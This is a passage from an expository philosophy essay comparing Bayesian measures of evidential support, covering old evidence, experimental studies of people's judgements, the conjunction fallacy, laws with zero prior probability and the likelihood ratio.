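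The argument also depends on assumptions about the world. Easwaran reports in *Bayesianism II* (2011) that neither object has to confirm the law, but that on very plausible assumptions the black raven confirms it far more than the other object does. The example assumes that non-black things vastly outnumber ravens, and that the numbers of ravens and of non-black things are the same whether or not the law is true.

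If we change the last assumption, the shoe may provide no support at all. Suppose the ten non-black ravens would add to the total number of non-black things, so that there are 900,000 non-black objects other than ravens whether or not the law is true. The shoe's Bayes factor is then exactly 1, while the black raven's remains 1.11, so the raven still supports the law more than the shoe does.

In Good's 1967 example, the assumption about the number of ravens fails, because there are 950 ravens if the law is false and only ten if it is true. Observing a black raven then lowers the probability of the law, so it is evidence against the law on every measure.

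How the observer collects the evidence also matters. If the observer had chosen a raven at random and then looked at its colour, the number of ravens would no longer affect the result. The chance of black would be 1 if the law is true and 949/950 if it is false, so a black raven would slightly support the law, even though the same bird would count against it under the other sampling method.

### Evidence already known

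Refusing to give any factual statement a probability of exactly 1 does not solve the problem of old evidence, because support also shrinks as P(e) approaches 1. The reason is clearest for D. The prior P(h) is an average of P(h|e) and P(h|not-e), so

D = P(not-e) × [P(h|e) − P(h|not-e)].

As e becomes more certain, P(not-e) approaches zero and D approaches zero with it.

Suppose that P(h|e) is 0.8 and P(h|not-e) is 0.2, and someone gradually becomes more confident of e while these two conditional probabilities stay fixed. (This is called Jeffrey conditioning.) The last column shows the measure that Christensen (1999) proposed as a remedy in *Measuring Confirmation*.

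| P(e) | P(h) | D | R (decibans) | L (decibans) | Z | P(h\|e) − P(h\|not-e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

L is usually limited too when P(e) is close to 1, even though it compares P(e|h) with P(e|not-h) and P(e) does not appear in its formula. P(e) is an average of these two likelihoods, so when it is close to 1 they usually have to be close to each other. Christensen calculates that if P(e) is 0.99 and P(h) is 0.75, the Bayes factor cannot exceed about 1.04. The limit is looser when h is itself almost certain, rising to 2 when P(h) is 0.98. If e entails h, L stays infinite and Z stays at 1 however confident we are of e, while D and R still shrink.

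Christensen's measure is D divided by P(not-e), the amount by which the probability of e could still rise. He argues that D counts only the further support that h would gain if e became certain. His measure also counts the support that h already receives from our confidence in e.

He also considers measuring support by how much the evidence changed the probability of h when it was first learned. Suppose a walker wonders whether deer live in a wood. He finds deer droppings, which make him almost certain, and later a shed antler, which barely changes his confidence. The droppings and the antler now seem equally good evidence, but only the droppings raised the probability much. This approach therefore makes present support depend on the order of discovery. Another approach is to use the probability h would have if the person did not know e, but that probability may have no definite value.

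Christensen's own measure also has trouble with the deer example. At first the droppings and the antler each score about 0.5. Once the walker finds the droppings, the antler's score falls almost to zero, because deer are now probable with or without an antler. After he finds both, neither scores much, although together they are the reason for his confidence. Christensen concludes that no measure based only on a person's current probabilities can capture our ordinary judgements here, because we separate specific evidence about the wood from background knowledge about deer, and current probabilities do not record that distinction.

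Eells and Fitelson criticized Christensen's measure in 2000 because it can rate one piece of evidence as stronger support for h than another even when h is less probable given the first. For example, if a fair die is rolled, "it shows a two" proves that the number is even, while "it does not show a three or a five" makes the probability of an even number 0.75. The measure gives the proof 0.60 and the weaker evidence 0.75, because the probability of an even number would be 0.4 if the die did not show a two, but 0 if it showed a three or a five.

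Changing the probabilities may work better than changing the measure. Carnap's starting function avoids the problem for all four measures, but it includes no evidence. In Christensen's example, it would therefore also remove the connection between antlers and deer, because people learned from experience that deer shed antlers. Whichever measure is used, someone still has to decide which knowledge to set aside.

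### Conclusions that hold under every measure

Horwich's argument about varied evidence does not depend on which of the four measures we use, because it compares pieces of evidence for a single hypothesis. He held that varied results support a theory more than repetitive ones because they tend to rule out more of its rivals, which leaves the theory with a higher posterior probability. If that is right, the varied results score higher on all four measures.

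Some comparisons between different hypotheses also hold on all nine of the measures that Brössel compares. They include those covered by the Weak Law of Likelihood, which James Joyce regards as essential to any Bayesian account of evidence. In the form used here, the law says that evidence supports h₁ more than h₂ if it is more probable given h₁ than given h₂, and less probable given not-h₁ than given not-h₂. The law doesn't apply when two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, as "all the marbles are red" and "all the marbles are S" do. Anyone who claims that the draws support one of these more than the other has to defend a measure first.

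## Which measure best matches people's judgements of evidence?

Philosophers often defend a measure with examples, as Sober and Schlesinger did, and expect readers to share their verdicts. Psychologists can test whether people do, and so find which measure comes closest to the ordinary notion of support, but their experiments can't show whether that notion is right. People misjudge probabilities in predictable ways, as Gigerenzer's gynaecologists did, and they may misjudge support too. The results still matter to anyone who, like Carnap, wants to replace an informal idea with a precise one, because a measure that conflicts with most ordinary judgements may be measuring something else.

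### Drawing balls from an urn

In 2007 Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson published an experiment comparing several measures, and Crupi and colleagues used its data to test more measures. For each of 26 participants, the experimenters secretly picked one of two urns at random. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. Ten balls were then drawn one at a time without replacement. After each draw, participants judged how strongly it affected the hypothesis that the urn was A and the hypothesis that it was B.

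A run of black balls shows how this task separates the measures.

| Draw | P(urn A) afterwards | D | R (decibans) | L (decibans) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First black ball | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| Second black ball | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.42 |
| Third black ball | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.48 |

On D and R, each black ball supports urn A less than the one before. On L and Z, each supports it slightly more.

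Crupi and colleagues calculated each measure's value from the contents of the urns and the earlier draws. They then correlated these values with each participant's ten judgements and averaged the correlations over the 26 participants. For R they used the ratio minus one, and for L they used Kemeny and Oppenheim's F, which ranks cases in the same order as L.

| Measure | Correlation for urn A | Correlation for urn B |
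|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| L (as F) | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Nozick's, P(e\|h) − P(e\|not-h) | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| Mortimer's, P(e\|h) − P(e) | 0.628 | 0.588 |
| R (as the ratio minus one) | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| Christensen's, P(h\|e) − P(h\|not-e) | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| Carnap's other measure, P(h and e) − P(h) × P(e) | 0.586 | 0.605 |
| D | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Rips's, 1 − P(not-h\|e)/P(not-h) | 0.549 | 0.631 |
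| Firmness, P(h\|e) | 0.488 | 0.508 |

Firmness did worst, which suggests that participants distinguished how strongly a ball supported a hypothesis from how sure they had become of it. D did little better than firmness. Z predicted the judgements better than D for 21 of the 26 participants on each hypothesis. Its lead over L was much smaller. Z did better than L for 18 participants on each hypothesis, but the difference in average correlation was not statistically significant for urn A and only just reached significance for urn B.

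Two measures that matched people's judgements less well help to explain why Z did well. Rips's measure equals Z when the evidence is favourable, and the ratio measure minus one equals Z when it is unfavourable, but neither did well over the whole series. Participants may have judged a rise in probability by the proportion of doubt it removed and a fall by the proportion of confidence it removed, which is how Z measures them.

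The success of Nozick's measure is a reason not to read too much into these figures. It did nearly as well as L even though it mishandles irrelevant evidence, such as an unrelated coin toss. Participants did not have to judge such evidence, so the experiment could not reveal this fault. The correlations also depend on a measure's scale, not only its ranking, so L in decibans would generally give different figures from F.

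A 1990 study by Osherson and colleagues provides separate evidence against R. It examined arguments about unfamiliar biological properties, such as robins' use of serotonin as a neurotransmitter. R always gives an argument the same score when its premise and conclusion change places, but people did not generally find the two versions equally strong.

### Uncertain evidence and everyday questions

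Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge evidence that is itself uncertain. A witness's testimony, for example, may make it probable but not certain that a defendant was at the scene of a crime. *Bayesian confirmation by uncertain evidence* (Mastropasqua, 2009) reports two experiments on such cases with students at the University of Trento.

The first experiment had 33 participants. They imagined 1,000 students, half of them male, divided into groups of ten. The experimenters described drawing one group at random and then one student from it. If the group had eight men and two women, for example, the student had an 80% chance of being male. Participants then considered four hypotheses about the student: owning a €10,000 motorbike, owning a €10,000 necklace, shaving regularly and regularly wearing eye make-up. For each, they dragged an icon along a scale, to the right if the information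 made the hypothesis more plausible, to the left if it made it less plausible, or to the middle if it had no effect. Each participant judged all four hypotheses at seven probabilities of the student being male, from 0% to 100%, making 28 judgements in total.

Afterwards they estimated how many of the 500 men and how many of the 500 women fitted each hypothesis. Mastropasqua used these estimates to calculate the probability of each hypothesis before and after the information, by Jeffrey conditioning. Suppose someone thinks that 50 of the men and 10 of the women own such a motorbike. The prior is 0.06. If the student is male with a probability of 80%, the new probability is

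0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084.

The second experiment had 34 new participants and gave them no percentages. They looked at a photograph of the student's hand, said whether it belonged to a man or a woman, and estimated the probability that they were right. The rest of the procedure was the same.

| Experiment | L (as F) | Z | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.662 |
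| Photographs of hands | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.605 |

These are again average correlations with the participants' judgements. This time L did slightly better than Z, and the difference was statistically significant in both experiments. The judged direction of support conflicted with the participant's own estimates in only 1.8% of judgements in the first experiment and 6.6% in the second.

The high correlations are weaker evidence for choosing between L and Z than they seem. F and Z can differ greatly in size, as in the motorbike example, where F is 0.18 and Z is 0.03. But they always agree on whether evidence is favourable, and this design has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable cases if participants associate two of the hypotheses with men and two with women. Any measure that gets the direction right will therefore match much of the variation in the judgements. Mastropasqua compared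 only L, Z and firmness, so the experiments do not show how well D or R would have matched the judgements.

Rusconi, Marelli and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence Evaluation*, compared L, Z and six measures that psychologists use to study which questions are worth asking. One of the six, called impact, is the absolute value of D. Overall, Z fitted people's judgements best. In the first experiment, 95 students read about an imaginary planet where a quarter of the inhabitants belonged to one species and three-quarters to another. They learned what percentage of each species had certain features, and then judged "yes" and "no" answers to questions about those features. Across the experiments, some participants rated how helpful an answer was and others rated how far it raised or lowered their belief.

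In *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (April 2026), Warstadt, Agha and Franke used everyday conversations, but asked people about relevance instead of support. They analysed answers from 220 people, after excluding 59 who failed attention or reasoning checks or whose answers were too insensitive to the task. In one story, a burglar asks an accomplice whether anyone is inside a house. The accomplice might reply that a light is on, that voices are coming from inside, or that the house has two entrances. Participants gave the probability of "yes" before and after the reply, and then rated the reply's relevance.

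A measure based on the Bayes factor, calculated from the participants' own probabilities, predicted the ratings better than any other single measure, including the plain change in probability (the size of D). In a second experiment that asked only about relevance, the fit was weaker but the measures ranked in the same order. The result favours L over D, but Warstadt and colleagues did not test Z, which, like L, gives every proof the same score. Relevance also differs somewhat from support, since some participants called a reply relevant even though it had not changed their own beliefs.

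Together, the experiments count against D as an account of ordinary judgement, but they do not decide between L and Z. Z matched people's judgements better in the experiments with urns and imaginary creatures, while L did better with uncertain evidence. Most participants were students, and the experiments made little use of the philosophical cases that separate L from Z most clearly, such as hypotheses that start out almost certain.

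### How sure people are of the probabilities

D, R, L and Z all satisfy Formality, so they depend only on the probabilities of h, e and their conjunction. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson (2007), in *Determinants of confirmation*, found that people's judgements sometimes violate this condition. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson (2010), in *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, identified one reason: people also consider how certain the probabilities are. Participants' judgements agreed with credible measures when they had exact values, but they judged the same evidence to have a more moderate effect when the values were uncertain.

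For example, one doctor may know from thousands of patients that a test detects 90% of cases, while another is only guessing at that figure. All four measures give a positive result the same score for both doctors, but people would probably be more cautious about the second doctor's result. This caution need not be a mistake, since Keynes too thought that the amount of evidence behind a probability might matter as well as its value. There is similar evidence in the relevance study, where changes in how committed people were to their probabilities helped to predict their ratings. The urn experiment gave participants exact figures, so it tested the measures under the conditions that suit them best.

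### Judging support and judging probability

Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016), in *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, found that people judge support better than probability, even though probability, or firmness, seems the simpler idea.

Tentori describes the design in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* The researchers first asked 100 female and 100 male undergraduates at University College London whether they had a driving licence, liked cigars, could ski and so on. The answers gave the actual probability of each characteristic among men and among women, and therefore how much learning a student's sex should change that probability. Other students from the same university then judged 56 arguments, each combining "X is a male student" or "X is a female student" with one of 28 hypotheses. The arguments included equal numbers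 of probable and improbable hypotheses, with the same mix of favourable, neutral and unfavourable evidence for both kinds. Participants judged the probability of each hypothesis and the impact of the evidence, then did so again 7 to 10 days later.

Participants' judgements of impact were more accurate than their judgements of probability and changed less between the two sessions. The finding about accuracy depends on a theory of support, because researchers have to choose a formula for impact before they can call a judgement of it correct, whereas they can check a judgement of probability against a survey alone. The finding about consistency does not depend on any such theory.

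Participants' judgements of impact also predicted whether they would overestimate or underestimate a probability. This suggests that when people are asked how probable something is, their answers may partly reflect how strongly the evidence supports it.

### The conjunction fallacy

The best-known error of this kind comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Between 80% and 90% of them ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The first statement can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

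In *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007) propose that such answers reflect sound judgements of support. Popper had already used coloured counters to show that evidence can support a conjunction more than either of its parts, and Linda may be a similar case. Suppose that 2% of women are bank tellers and that one in five tellers is an active feminist. Suppose also that, among women who fit the description, 1% are tellers and four in five of those tellers are active feminists.

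| Hypothesis | Probability before the description | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Bank teller and feminist | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The conjunction is still less probable, but the description has doubled its probability and halved that of "bank teller". D, R, L and Z all give the conjunction a positive score and "bank teller" a negative one. The explanation therefore works whichever of the four measures people follow, so its success would not favour any of them.

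An older objection is that participants misunderstand the question. They might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist", or "probable" to mean "plausible". Researchers have tested this by adding "bank teller and not a feminist" to the options, by offering real money for bets, and by reminding participants that both events must happen for a bet to win. Tentori reports that these changes reduced errors, but that most people still made them.

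Other theories accept the error and explain it differently. Some hold that people average the probabilities of the two parts, and others blame random mistakes in judgement. Both kinds predict more errors when the added part seems more probable. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, tested this in four studies by separating the probability of the added part from the support for it. In one question, O. has a degree in violin performance, and participants chose the most probable of three hypotheses:

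- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most participants judged that the degree gave more support to "gives music lessons", but that "owns an umbrella" was more probable. Of those who committed the fallacy, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. In a similar question about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers included "can ski" and 21% "has a driving licence". Explanations based on averaging or random error predict the reverse.

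The results do not show that support fully explains the conjunction fallacy. Schupbach (2012), in *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?*, reports cases that meet all the conditions of the 2007 account, yet people tend not to commit the fallacy in them. Defenders of the account replied that these cases, properly understood, do not undermine it, and added new data.

Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, suggest that participants may have been responding to relevance, since music lessons are relevant to a conversation about someone with a violin degree and an umbrella is not. In two experiments, the researchers made the added statement relevant without changing its probability or the support for it, and more people committed the fallacy. Relevance therefore seems to have an effect of its own. Another proposal models these judgements with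 the mathematics of quantum theory, but Tentori and Crupi (2013), in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, object that existing findings either contradict it or give it only limited support.

Support may also help to explain errors that involve no conjunction. In a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people read a description of a man from a group of lawyers and engineers. They judged his profession largely by the description and gave little weight to how many of each the group contained. In *Reasoning with alternatives as Bayesian confirmation*, Sablé-Meyer, Guerrini and Mascarenhas argue that people facing several options often pick the one that best explains the evidence, even if another is more probable. They found that measures combining likelihoods with posterior probabilities predicted people's choices better than posterior probabilities alone.

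## Can evidence support a hypothesis whose prior probability is zero?

Every hypothesis in these experiments had some chance of being true before the evidence came in, but a scientific law may have none. In Carnap's systems, a law about infinitely many individuals has probability zero before any evidence and after any finite amount of it. Popper thought all universal theories have probability zero. If support is an increase in probability, it seems that no observation has ever supported a law.

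Let h be "all the marbles are red", and suppose there are N marbles. Carnap's measure m* gives each possible number of red marbles, from zero to N, the same weight, so P(h) is 1/(N + 1). The evidence e is that the first n marbles drawn are all red. By the same reasoning, P(e) is 1/(n + 1). Since h entails e,

P(h|e) = P(h)/P(e) = (n + 1)/(N + 1).

This is roughly the proportion of the marbles that someone has already checked. To make the law more probable than not, they would have to check about half of all the marbles.

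The difference measure D is n/(N + 1) and the relative distance measure Z is n/N, so both shrink to zero as N grows. The ratio P(h|e)/P(h) is n + 1 however many marbles there are. The Bayes factor is N(n + 1)/(N − n), which approaches n + 1 as N grows. The table shows the results for nine red marbles.

| Number of marbles | Prior | Posterior | D | Z | R (decibans) | L (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
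| 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0.090 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Limit as N grows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Whether evidence can support a law about infinitely many things depends on the measure. Take the law that all marbles in an infinite collection are red. On D and Z, nine million red marbles would support it no more than nine would. D also gives a score of zero to a marble that is not red, although that marble refutes the law. R and L rise with every red marble and fall to minus infinity at the first one that is not red.

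The zero-probability result predates Carnap. Laplace calculated the probability of another sunrise after 6,000 years of daily sunrises as 0.9999995. As *Popper's Falsification and Corroboration from the Statistical Perspectives* recounts, the philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that on Laplace's assumptions the probability that the sun will always rise is still zero.

### Support at exactly zero

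The last row of the table is a limit. When P(h) is exactly zero, P(h|e)/P(h) is 0/0, which is undefined. The other form of R, P(e|h)/P(e), can still be defined if P(e|h) has a value, but P(e|h) is usually defined as P(h and e)/P(h), which is also 0/0.

Taking conditional probability as basic, instead of defining it by division, avoids this problem. Popper's axioms do this, and P(h) is then the probability of h given a tautology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had already studied axioms of this kind in 1940. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) assigns probability zero to both "all planets move in circles" and "all planets move in ellipses". But a circle is a kind of ellipse, so the probability of the second law given the first is 1.

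The value of P(e|h) is often clear from what h means. Kuipers (1999), in *Quantitative Confirmation, and Its Qualitative Consequences*, mentions hypotheses that entail the evidence and hypotheses that state a coin's exact chance of landing heads. If the prior is uniform over all chances from 0 to 1, each exact value has a prior probability of zero. Suppose the coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses. This result has a probability of 0.267 if the chance of heads is exactly 0.7, and 1/11 overall, so R is 4.7 decibans. For a chance of exactly 0.2, R is −20.6 decibans.

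Kuipers therefore counts e as confirming h when P(e|h) is greater than P(e), and measures the support by the ratio of the first to the second. For priors between 0 and 1, this condition is equivalent to the usual one that P(h|e) is greater than P(h), but only Kuipers's condition allows support when the prior is zero. He finds it "very strange" that, on D, all evidence is irrelevant to a hypothesis with a prior of zero, and would object less if D were undefined there.

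When P(h) is zero, P(e|not-h) equals P(e), so R and L give h the same score. But they give its negation different scores. After nine red marbles, "not all the marbles are red" scores −10 decibans on L but 0 on R, because its probability has stayed at 1.

Popper's measure of corroboration, C, also allows evidence to support a hypothesis whose prior is zero, but in that case it no longer penalizes untested additions to a theory. The penalty comes from a factor that Popper added to E, and when the prior is zero this factor is 1, so C is the same as E. Suppose Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories of light both have zero probability, and both entail an optical result whose probability is 0.2. C is then 0.67 for both. The penalty therefore disappears for universal theories, the ones Popper most wanted to compare.

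Popper discussed a related problem with his measure of content, 1 − P(h), which gives every law a content of 1, the same as a contradiction. He proposed ranking laws by a "fine structure" in which one law has more content than another if it is less probable in every sufficiently large finite universe, so the law about circles has more content than the law about ellipses. Bruce Langtry called the idea "quite bankrupt", because probability no longer has the relation to content that Popper's book relies on. The ranking makes sense where one law entails another, but it does not provide the numbers that C needs to restore the penalty.

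### Must laws have zero probability?

All this assumes that laws have zero probability, and Popper gave several arguments that they must. In one, he treats a law as an endless conjunction of statements, such as "the first marble is red", "the second marble is red", and so on. If the statements are independent and each has the same probability below 1, the probability of the conjunction is zero. Even if each has a probability of 0.999, the probability that 10,000 of them are all true is only about 0.00005.

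Popper defended independence by saying that any link between the marbles would be like a causal connection, which logic cannot supply. But Carnap had rejected m† because it makes the marbles independent. Popper replied that we can still learn from experience, because C can rise while the probability stays at zero. This answers the objection that independence rules out learning, but it does not show that independence is neutral, because assuming independence means being certain, before looking, that some marble is not red.

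Popper's favourite proof does not need independence among the marbles. "All the marbles are red" entails that the chance of a red marble is 1. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, any exact value has zero probability, so the law does too. This again depends on the choice of prior. In 1939 Harold Jeffreys chose differently, giving the law a probability of 1/2 and spreading the other 1/2 evenly over the remaining chances. The Bayes factor after n red marbles is still n + 1, so the posterior is

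P(h|e) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After nine red marbles, the law's probability rises from 1/2 to 0.909. D is therefore 0.41, so the evidence now supports the law on D too. L is 10 decibans, the same as when the prior was zero, while R falls to 2.6 decibans. Jeffreys's prior shows that a law can have a positive probability, but not that 1/2 is the right value.

In 1966 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built systems like Carnap's that give laws positive priors. He first assigned probabilities to statements about which kinds of individual exist. For the marbles, the options are that all are red, none are, or only some are. If each option has a prior of 1/3, and all proportions are equally probable when only some are red, drawing nine red marbles again raises the law's probability to 0.909. Hintikka's systems have a parameter besides λ, and as it grows, the probabilities of laws shrink towards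 the zero that Carnap's systems give them, so someone still has to choose how probable a law is initially.

Richard Jeffrey suggested that laws could have infinitesimal priors, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Nine red marbles would multiply such a prior by ten. D would then be positive, but no finite amount of evidence would raise the law's probability to an ordinary positive number.

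Popper also argued from rival laws. Infinitely many incompatible laws fit any set of data, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so they can all be positive only if they shrink quickly enough, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys had proposed giving higher probabilities to simpler laws, meaning those with fewer adjustable parameters. Popper objected that this can be inconsistent. "All planets move in circles" is simpler than "all planets move in ellipses", but it cannot be more probable, because a circle is a kind of ellipse and so the first law entails the second. This objection fails if the rival is "all planets move in ellipses that are not circles", because then neither law entails the other. Popper would still call the circle law less probable, since fewer possible sets of observations fit it, but this assumes that all the possibilities have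 equal weight.

Popper also tried to turn one of Jeffreys's results against him. Jeffreys had shown that if a law has a positive prior and its predictions keep succeeding, the probability of the next success must approach 1. Otherwise P(e) would shrink towards zero, and P(h)/P(e) would eventually exceed 1. Popper replied that, for any series of coin tosses, one can construct a law that fits all the results so far and predicts heads next, and another that fits them and predicts tails, so both outcomes would be almost certain. But Jeffreys's result applies to a single law over a long run of successes, and does not specify how long the run must be. A law that predicts a change at toss 1,000 is different from one that predicts a change at toss 1,001. There are infinitely many such laws, so most must have tiny priors, and a thousand successes may be far too few to make their next predictions probable.

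The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 1973 that the logical probability of laws need not be zero. Peter Urbach writes in his BSPS obituary, *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, that this removed "an essential plank" from Popper's philosophy. It did not remove Popper's case against treating support as a probability, because the example with coloured counters uses only ordinary positive priors. Gemes, in *Inductive Skepticism and the Probability Calculus I*, argues more generally that formal proofs cannot settle whether induction works. Both positions are logically consistent, so each needs assumptions from outside the probability calculus.

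In *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* (2006), Contessa challenged two of the three assumptions behind what he took to be Popper's main argument. *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006) replied that Popper's case does not require an infinite universe, and that it is enough if some laws have zero probability.

This weaker claim is hard to deny. At most ten incompatible hypotheses can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so one could list all those with positive probability one after another. No list can contain every real number, so if there is a separate hypothesis for each exact value of a physical constant, most of them must have zero probability. The question of whether evidence can support a hypothesis with zero prior probability therefore remains even if Popper was wrong about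 laws in general.

### Confirming the next instance

Carnap accepted that laws about an infinite universe have zero probability, and looked for another meaning of "well confirmed". He imagined an engineer who relies on the laws of mechanics to build a bridge and calls them very reliable. The engineer would bet that this bridge will conform to the laws, but not that they hold without exception everywhere in space and time. Carnap therefore defined the instance confirmation of a law as the probability that a new individual will conform to it. After nine red marbles, the instance confirmation of "all the marbles are red" is 10/11, or 0.909, even if there are infinitely many marbles. It was 1/2 beforehand, so D is 0.41 for the prediction that the next marble is red but zero for the law.

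For a law such as "all swans are white", Carnap also defined qualified-instance confirmation, the probability that the next swan will be white. Suppose the language has only the predicates "swan" and "white", and someone has seen only nine green leaves. Instance confirmation rises from 3/4 to 12/13, because the next individual is now less likely to be a swan. Qualified-instance confirmation stays at 1/2, so on this measure the leaves do not confirm the law.

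Carnap concluded that people can predict the next swan's colour directly from the swans they have seen, without first showing that the law is probable. Laws are still convenient instruments for finding such predictions. Spohn notes that laws over an infinite domain also have zero probability in Carnap's later work. He adds that it was natural to replace the old rule that instances confirm laws with a principle about how instances bear on further instances.

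Instance confirmation can be high even for a law known to be false. If 999 of the 1,000 marbles drawn so far are red, the probability that the next one is red is 0.998, although the one exception has refuted the law that all the marbles are red. Instance confirmation may satisfy an engineer, but it is not what a physicist means by saying that the evidence supports a law of nature.

### What such support is worth

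Good advised adding the weight of evidence to the prior log odds. If the prior is zero, the log odds are minus infinity, and no finite weight can change them. Kuipers accepts that support for a hypothesis with a zero prior is "not rewarded" by a higher probability, but he suggests that it might still justify accepting the hypothesis. Suppose someone normally accepts a hypothesis once its probability reaches 95%. Raising a probability from 5% to 95% multiplies it by 19, so they could also accept any hypothesis, even one with a prior of zero, once P(e|h)/P(e) reaches 19. Eighteen red marbles would then be enough to accept "all the marbles are red".

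This rule accepts two incompatible hypotheses, because "The first 18 marbles are red and the others are not" also entails the evidence and gets the same ratio. Kuipers's rule treats each hypothesis as if its prior were 5%, but no more than 20 incompatible hypotheses could have that prior at once.

A more modest interpretation is that support for a hypothesis with zero prior probability shows how the evidence affects nearby hypotheses. In the coin example, the ratio for a chance of exactly 0.7 is 2.9. The probability that the chance lies between 0.69 and 0.71 rises by almost the same factor, from 0.02 to 0.059. With infinitely many marbles, m* gives "at least 99% of the marbles are red" a prior of 0.01. Nine red marbles raise this to 0.096, and 500 raise it to 0.993. The exact law still has zero probability, but the evidence makes it very probable that the law is at least nearly true.

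Popper did not seek high probabilities, so he did not see the zero as a defect. This kind of support is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a law is exactly true, because the posterior stays at zero. But they can still compare exact hypotheses. For example, seven heads in ten tosses are 2.3 times as probable if the chance of heads is exactly 0.7 as if it is exactly 0.5, and the calculation requires no prior for either hypothesis.

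## Do likelihoods measure support without priors?

Likelihoods are best able to measure support without priors in cases like the coin whose chance of heads is either 0.7 or 0.5. Both hypotheses are simple, so the likelihood ratio after seven heads in ten tosses is 2.3, whatever anyone believed about the coin beforehand.

According to the law of likelihood, which generalizes from such cases, e favours h₁ over h₂ exactly when P(e|h₁) is greater than P(e|h₂). Most of its defenders add that the likelihood ratio, P(e|h₁)/P(e|h₂), measures how strongly e favours h₁ over h₂. Likelihoodists think a theory of evidence should stop there. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, they deal only in ratios of "completely objective likelihoods".

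The statistician George Barnard was arguing for likelihood ratios as a measure of evidence by 1949. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the law of likelihood in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), and the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards built a method of inference on it in *Likelihood* (1972), where he called the logarithm of a likelihood "support". The best-known defence of the law is *Statistical Evidence* (1997), by the statistician Richard Royall. Hacking later rejected the law in his review of Edwards's book, and in 1980 he denied that there is a logic of statistical inference.

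Royall separated three questions: how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another, what to believe, and what to do. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, gives the example of Eve, who tests positive for a skin disease. The test is positive for 95% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 19, which answers the first question. If only one person in 10,000 has the disease, the probability that Eve has it is still about 0.002, so her doctor needs the prior to know what to believe. What to do also depends on the treatment. The doctor might prescribe a harmless medicine at once, but would want to be much surer before prescribing one that can injure healthy people.

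Royall gave the ratios some meaning by comparing them with draws from an urn. One urn holds only white balls, and another holds equal numbers of white and black. Someone draws balls from one of the urns, replacing each before drawing the next. Every white ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Three in a row give 8, which Royall called fairly strong evidence, and five give 32, which he called strong. In Good's units these are 9 and 15 decibans. The benchmarks are conventions, and Tokhadze, who uses 8 as a cut-off, warns against attaching much significance to it.

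### What the ratio measures

People often conflate three claims about the likelihood ratio: that calculating it doesn't require P(h), that it is the right measure of support, and that support is always a relation between two rival hypotheses. Someone can accept any one of these and doubt the others.

For simple hypotheses, the likelihood ratio can be calculated without priors. Halpern and Pucella (2003), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, imagine a coin that is either fair or double-headed, with no information about how the coin was chosen. If it lands heads on all twenty tosses, the likelihood ratio in favour of "double-headed" is 2²⁰, just over a million.

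Halpern and Pucella wanted a score for each hypothesis, so they divided its likelihood by the sum of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses. After one head, "double-headed" scores 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, when "fair" is the only alternative. This equals the posterior from equal priors, though Halpern and Pucella advise against thinking of it as a probability. The score also depends on which hypotheses are on the list. Adding the hypothesis that the coin has a 3/4 chance of heads lowers the score for "double-headed" to 0.44. The ratio of its likelihood to that of "fair" stays at 2, because that ratio doesn't depend on the other hypotheses.

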